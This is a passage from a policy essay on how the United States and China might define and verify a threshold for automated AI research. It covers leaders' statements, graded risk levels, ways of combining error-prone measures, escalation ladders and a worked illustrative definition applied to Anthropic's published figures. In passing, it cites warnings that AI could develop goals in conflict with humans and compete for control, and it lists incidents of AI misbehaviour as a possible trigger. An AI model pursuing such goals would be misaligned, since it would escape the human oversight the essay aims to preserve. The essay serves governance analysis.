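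The US government wants to cooperate with China on specific dangers without giving up its lead. At the September summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more open to exchanges in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping "human judgement firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

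On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met Xi that day, and at a press conference on 20 November he said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". His position may have shifted, or he may object to global bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed people should stay involved in military decisions. Neither Trump nor Bessent announced a measure or threshold for automated research, and jacquesthibs notes that China's short account of the meeting gives little more detail. Trump also suggested at the press conference that exporting advanced chips had helped other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

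Beijing also wants safety rules that don't stop it from catching up. In July Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control", then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a veiled criticism of chip controls. China's cyberspace regulator had warned in 2025 that AI could make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with people for control. But Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that State Security Minister Chen Yixin put threats to social stability first in a September essay and didn't mention human extinction.

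The *Qiushi* article of 16 November went further than Chen, warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers take its phrase for "explosion" to mean only a burst of intelligence. On the same day, *Qiushi* published an essay in which Zhou Guoping (2026) called AI a machine that people build and doubted that machine learning could produce revolutionary ideas. Someone who agrees with him may see little point in a treaty on fully automated research.

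### Liu Chong's case for several levels

Liu Chong, of a state-linked Chinese institute, has argued that graded risk levels suit AI better than one red line. The idea fits AI research, which is being automated gradually. The United States and China might exchange figures at the first level, hold urgent talks at a later one, and make threats only at the highest.

Grades could also help the leader, because a government can more easily admit crossing a threshold if the result is extra reporting rather than sabotage. The follower would see how reporting worked before it had to report too.

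But each boundary would still need a definition, and with four levels, rivals could disagree about three boundaries instead of one. A developer could also move up in small steps, none large enough to justify a strong response. Deterrence would still require the boundary of the highest level to be as clear as any single red line.

Liu's proposal fits a wider Chinese criticism of borrowing from nuclear arms control. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology overlooks basic differences between the two, and that a Cold War frame leaves out countries other than the two rivals. This criticism doesn't rule out limits on AI, but Chinese negotiators may be wary of a proposal that presents full automation as the AI equivalent of a nuclear attack.

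### Definitions that each side might accept

Neither government has published a definition of automated research that it would accept from the other, so the rest of this section is inferred from their interests and public statements.

The US government would probably reject a low absolute cap on research-agent compute, a speedup threshold of two, and any task-share threshold that American companies have already passed. It might accept a percentage cap, because the United States has so much compute to divide, but companies would resist disclosing how they use their compute. A flag for large closed loops would be easier to accept if reporting were the only consequence.

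China would probably reject a percentage cap, a freeze at current levels and any measure that relied on chip controls for enforcement. It could accept an absolute cap set well above what Chinese developers use, since the United States would have to comply first. It might also accept a flag for closed loops with a high minimum size, though it would worry that American inspectors could learn how Chinese engineers get so much out of scarce chips.

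The United States and China would probably find it easiest to accept a definition based on a short list of decisions reserved for people, such as starting a large training run or letting agents choose their own experiments. Xi and Bessent already speak of human control in similar terms, and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons also reserved a decision for people. The list would work the same way for a state with 100 megawatts as for one with 1,000. It would let both countries continue their AI research, which is part of its appeal but also its main weakness, because signatures are easy to fake. I expect the two governments to agree on the list long before they agree on a test of whether people are really making the decisions.

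### Could somebody else write it?

The United States and China might be less likely to see a text as a trap if it came from a third party. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that it was "past time" for international frameworks. In an interview with the Party newspaper *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026), the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi called for an efficient international body with the power to act, and said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush.

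The two governments disagree about where such a body would belong. China wants the United Nations to play the central role, and Xi has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States rejects regulation through international bodies and is unlikely to see one based in Shanghai as neutral.

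Scientists are a more promising source of wording. The group behind the Beijing red lines met again in London in April 2026, with prominent Chinese and Western researchers, and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). These scientists could draft definitions and worked examples without committing either government. A country such as Switzerland, which hosted the 2024 talks, could then host technical meetings where officials from both sides apply the draft to the same hypothetical laboratories and compare their conclusions. Countries with large data centres, such as Singapore and Malaysia, could report what runs there, but they need American chips and trade with China, so the United States and China might each suspect them of favouring the other.

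## Combining measures into a usable threshold

No single measure of automated AI research is at once precise, hard to game, visible to a rival, early and acceptable to both sides. Governments could combine several, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another. How they combine them determines whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly missed crossings.

### Four ways to combine measures

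Suppose two measures each wrongly flag 5 per cent of the projects that haven't crossed the line and miss 20 per cent of those that have, and that their errors are independent. Requiring a project to meet both cuts false alarms to 0.25 per cent, because both measures must be wrong at once, but raises misses to 36 per cent, because an error in either is enough to miss a crossing. Accepting either one raises false alarms to 9.75 per cent and cuts misses to 4 per cent.

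Governments could also use the measures in sequence, with an indicator that is easy to monitor triggering a closer test. The indicator can produce many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to an inspection. Suppose it flags 30 per cent of innocent projects and misses 5 per cent of crossings, while the closer test wrongly flags 5 per cent and misses 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the two steps together would wrongly flag 1.5 per cent of innocent projects and miss 14.5 per cent of crossings.

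| Rule | False alarms | Missed crossings |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 5% | 20% |
| Both must be met | 0.25% | 36% |
| Either is enough | 9.75% | 4% |
| Loose indicator, then closer test | 1.5% | 14.5% |

A weighted index adds the scores together. A low cutoff makes it behave more like the "either" rule, and a high one more like the "both" rule. But a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another, so a laboratory where AI writes all the code could exceed the cutoff even if people choose every experiment.

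The measures' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Several measures draw on the same internal logs, and a developer that edits those logs can defeat all of those measures. Governments should therefore combine measures from different sources, such as chip records and tests of staff.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developing a model above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance. A network of AI safety institutes could then order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. If the same sequence were applied to automated research, the first indicator would have to be the compute that research agents use.

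### How false alarms add up

A 5 per cent error rate sounds low, but a rival would check several projects many times. With eight projects checked each quarter, and an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34

or about 34 per cent. Over a year of such checks it is 81 per cent. The "either" rule raises the quarterly figure to 56 per cent, and the sequence lowers it to 11 per cent.

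Even a fairly good test may produce mostly false alarms, because crossings are rare. Suppose one check in 100 concerns a project that has crossed the threshold. In 1,000 checks, a single measure detects eight of the ten crossings and raises about 50 false alarms, so only 14 per cent of its alarms are real, compared with 37 per cent for the sequence.

### Stronger steps need stronger evidence

Whether a 14 per cent chance justifies action depends on the action. Acting makes sense when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm done by acting on a false alarm and M is the harm that acting on a real one would prevent. A mistaken request for consultation does little harm, and if a justified request would prevent 20 times as much, a 5 per cent chance is enough. If mistaken sabotage does nine times as much harm as justified sabotage prevents, the chance has to exceed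 90 per cent.

The two governments could agree on a ladder of this kind, much like Liu Chong's graded levels.

| Step | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|
| Request for consultation | One cheap indicator above its limit |
| Inspection or release of logs | A second indicator from a different source, or no credible answer |
| Suspension of the project | Inspectors find that it meets the full definition |
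| Sabotage or force | The same finding, independent confirmation and a refusal to stop |

A state that believes its survival is at risk will value M far more highly, and might strike on weak evidence regardless of what the ladder allows. The lower steps give it a chance to find out more before deciding whether to strike.

### Proposals that tie steps to automation

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose an "if-then" approach. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer exceeded a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and compute into safety research, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. The report suggests that concrete thresholds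 could help people with different forecasts to compromise. That seems plausible, since sceptics give up little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would draft the thresholds with advice from companies and outside evaluators. Fist and colleagues give examples but stress that they are not proposals. They include

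- a set rate of improvement from one model to the next;
- an AI system that efficiently breaks a widely used encryption method;
- an AI-designed biological weapon that is cheap to make;
- incidents of AI misbehaviour that cause a set amount of harm.

Only the rate of improvement is closely related to automation, because a model built entirely by people could also break encryption. A breach would trigger only "consideration" of a response, which political leaders would choose. This flexibility may suit domestic policy, but a rival couldn't predict what would follow a breach. The report also recommends that the United States develop shared guidelines with China while tightening chip controls to extend the American lead, a combination Chinese officials would probably distrust.

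Fist and colleagues also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 with a trigger closer to automation. It would require reports on internal models that, "when unprompted", have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. "Materially" is too vague to justify a threat, but it may be precise enough for a reporting requirement.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes Plan A, a much more ambitious scheme in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two governments would track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate.

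Plan A bases its rules on what AI systems can do and where they run, instead of how much research they do. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* puts all AI systems used for AI research in an "extreme risk" tier and requires them to run in special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors check that companies keep logs. The same rules apply whether AI does 5 per cent of a laboratory's research or all of it. The governments would not have to measure automation, but they would still have to agree on what counts as AI research and where to set the ceiling. Each country's regulators would make routine decisions, and the two leaders would settle serious disputes.

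Lifland and others, as summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, propose capping the compute used for capability research and making developers wait before using a new model in AI research. A waiting period is attractive because inspectors need only the dates when the model was ready and when developers started using it in AI research.

The draft treaties come from private researchers, not governments. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains a useful legal presumption. If a project breaks the treaty's limits without its agency's permission, states will assume that the project aims to create superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended.

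### An illustrative draft definition

The following text is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has proposed it.

A state crosses the threshold when a line of AI capability research that it hosts, funds or directs meets four conditions: (1) AI systems lead or perform every task, including the choice of experiments; (2) this continues for at least 60 days in any 90-day period; (3) in those 60 days, the research agents and the experiments they start use at least 5 × 10^24 eight-bit operations; and (4) qualified people approve fewer than nine in ten of the major decisions, meaning changes of direction and the ten largest experiments each week. A person is qualified only if she has the power to refuse and, in an independent test within the past six months, rejected at least seven of ten flawed proposals and accepted at least seven of ten sound ones. Lines of research that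 use one another's results to choose experiments count as one.

The compute floor equals about 1,100 B200 chips running for 60 days at a fifth of their rated speed. Someone who tossed a coin would pass the approval test only about 3 per cent of the time.

A developer could cross this threshold with one automated project while thousands of people still worked on others. The definition therefore gives earlier warning than one that requires the whole developer to be fully automated, and a crossing should lead to inspection or suspension, not immediate sabotage.

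Requiring all four conditions makes false alarms rare but crossings easier to miss. If inspectors recognise each condition 95 per cent of the time when it is met, and their errors are independent, they will miss about 19 per cent of crossings. A presumption like the one in the draft treaty would help. Once inspectors had established the first three conditions, the state would have to prove that qualified people were approving the major decisions, so missing records would count against it.

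### Applying the definition to Anthropic

Anthropic has published more of the necessary figures than most developers. The cutoffs in this table are invented because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its automation figures would trigger limits, as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

| Measure | Cutoff | Latest public figure | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | 75% | Over 90% (November) | Yes |
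| Tasks at "collaborates" or higher | 75% | Over 90% (August) | Yes |
| Tasks that AI leads | 50% | 26% (August) | No, as of August |
| Fully autonomous research areas | One | None of those measured (August) | No, as of August |
| Research speedup | 2 | Pace of progress 1.9 times as fast, interval 1.5 to 2.8 (November) | Cannot be decided |
| Ratio of agents to researchers | 10 to 1 | About 30,000 agents, no matching headcount (August) | Cannot be decided |
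| Research-agent compute | 10,000 chips | None | Cannot be decided |
| Experimental compute that agents allocate | 50% | None | Cannot be decided |
| Approvers who pass the test | Below 90% | None | Cannot be decided |
| Illustrative definition | All four conditions | Incomplete | Cannot be decided |

Anthropic's November declaration doesn't establish the speedup, because it relied partly on expectations. Fist and colleagues note that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August.

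Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how the measures are combined. If any one measure were enough, Anthropic would have crossed on code share alone. If all were required, it would not have crossed in August, whatever the missing figures are, because AI led only 26 per cent of the work. If code share is taken as 90 per cent, an index that weighted it equally with the share of tasks AI leads would be 58 per cent. Giving the task share three times the weight would lower the index to 42 per cent. If the measures were applied in sequence, starting with code share, the result would have triggered a closer test that only people with access to Anthropic's records could carry out.

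It is also unclear, for the same reason, whether Anthropic meets the illustrative definition. Published figures don't show whether any line of its capability research is a closed loop, how much compute that line uses or how well its approvers judge flawed work. A rival can't use the definition without inspections or disclosed records.

### Changing the numbers

The governments could put the four conditions in the treaty itself and let a standing commission adjust the number of days, the compute floor and the test scores. The commission could meet every three months and whenever a developer began using a new generation of models for research. Both governments would have to agree to any change, and scientists could advise but not vote.

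The text also has to say what happens if the two states can't agree. If the threshold expires without agreement, either state can end it by refusing to negotiate. The compute floor could instead fall automatically each year, like the indexed cap on research-agent compute, but it may not fall fast enough. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If research agents became efficient at that rate, a project at today's floor would need only 5 × 10^23 operations next year. If the floor fell to a third of its current level, it would be about 1.7 × 10^24, and the project would no longer be covered. A lower floor also covers more ordinary work, so projects between the new floor and the old one should only have to report until both governments confirm the change.

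New methods could cause harder disputes than outdated numbers. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that models might be able to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but the Americans want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would leave each country able to destroy the other's computing power but has no procedure for deciding such cases, and that Washington and Beijing probably would not accept the same tie-breaker. A reply from the Plan A side says that the team debated how much structure to impose, and that handling disputes case by case would still improve on the present.

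The critic is right that governments would want to know the procedure before accepting that risk. Without an arbiter that both states trust, though, a procedure can do little more than settle what happens during the dispute. The states could treat a contested method as covered for 60 days, with reporting but no penalties, while experts from both sides tested it. This coverage would be temporary, like the emergency changes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the experts still disagreed, either state could suspend the rule for that method without leaving the agreement.

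### The case for a deliberately vague line

Some people would rather not set numerical thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

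A vague line has other advantages. If the line doesn't set a specific limit, such as 60 days, a developer can't evade it by stopping on day 59. The line can also cover methods its drafters didn't foresee, and the government making the threat doesn't lose credibility each time it ignores a small breach.

However, a threat has to persuade its target that holding back will keep it safe. In the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic asks readers to imagine replacing radar with a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", whose agreement would be the only sign of a nuclear launch. A government facing such a panel would suspect that its rival might attack for some unrelated reason and blame AI.

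A state can get some of the benefits of vagueness by defining the line clearly and leaving its strongest response uncertain. In the earlier example, where state B gained 30 by crossing and lost 100 if struck, a vague line failed to deter it. With a clear line and an uncertain response, the chance of a strike after a crossing might still be 50 per cent, but the chance of a mistaken strike could fall from 30 to 5 per cent. Crossing would then add 45 to B's expected loss, more than the 30 it would gain, so B would hold back. This fails if B puts the chance of a strike after a crossing below 35 per cent.
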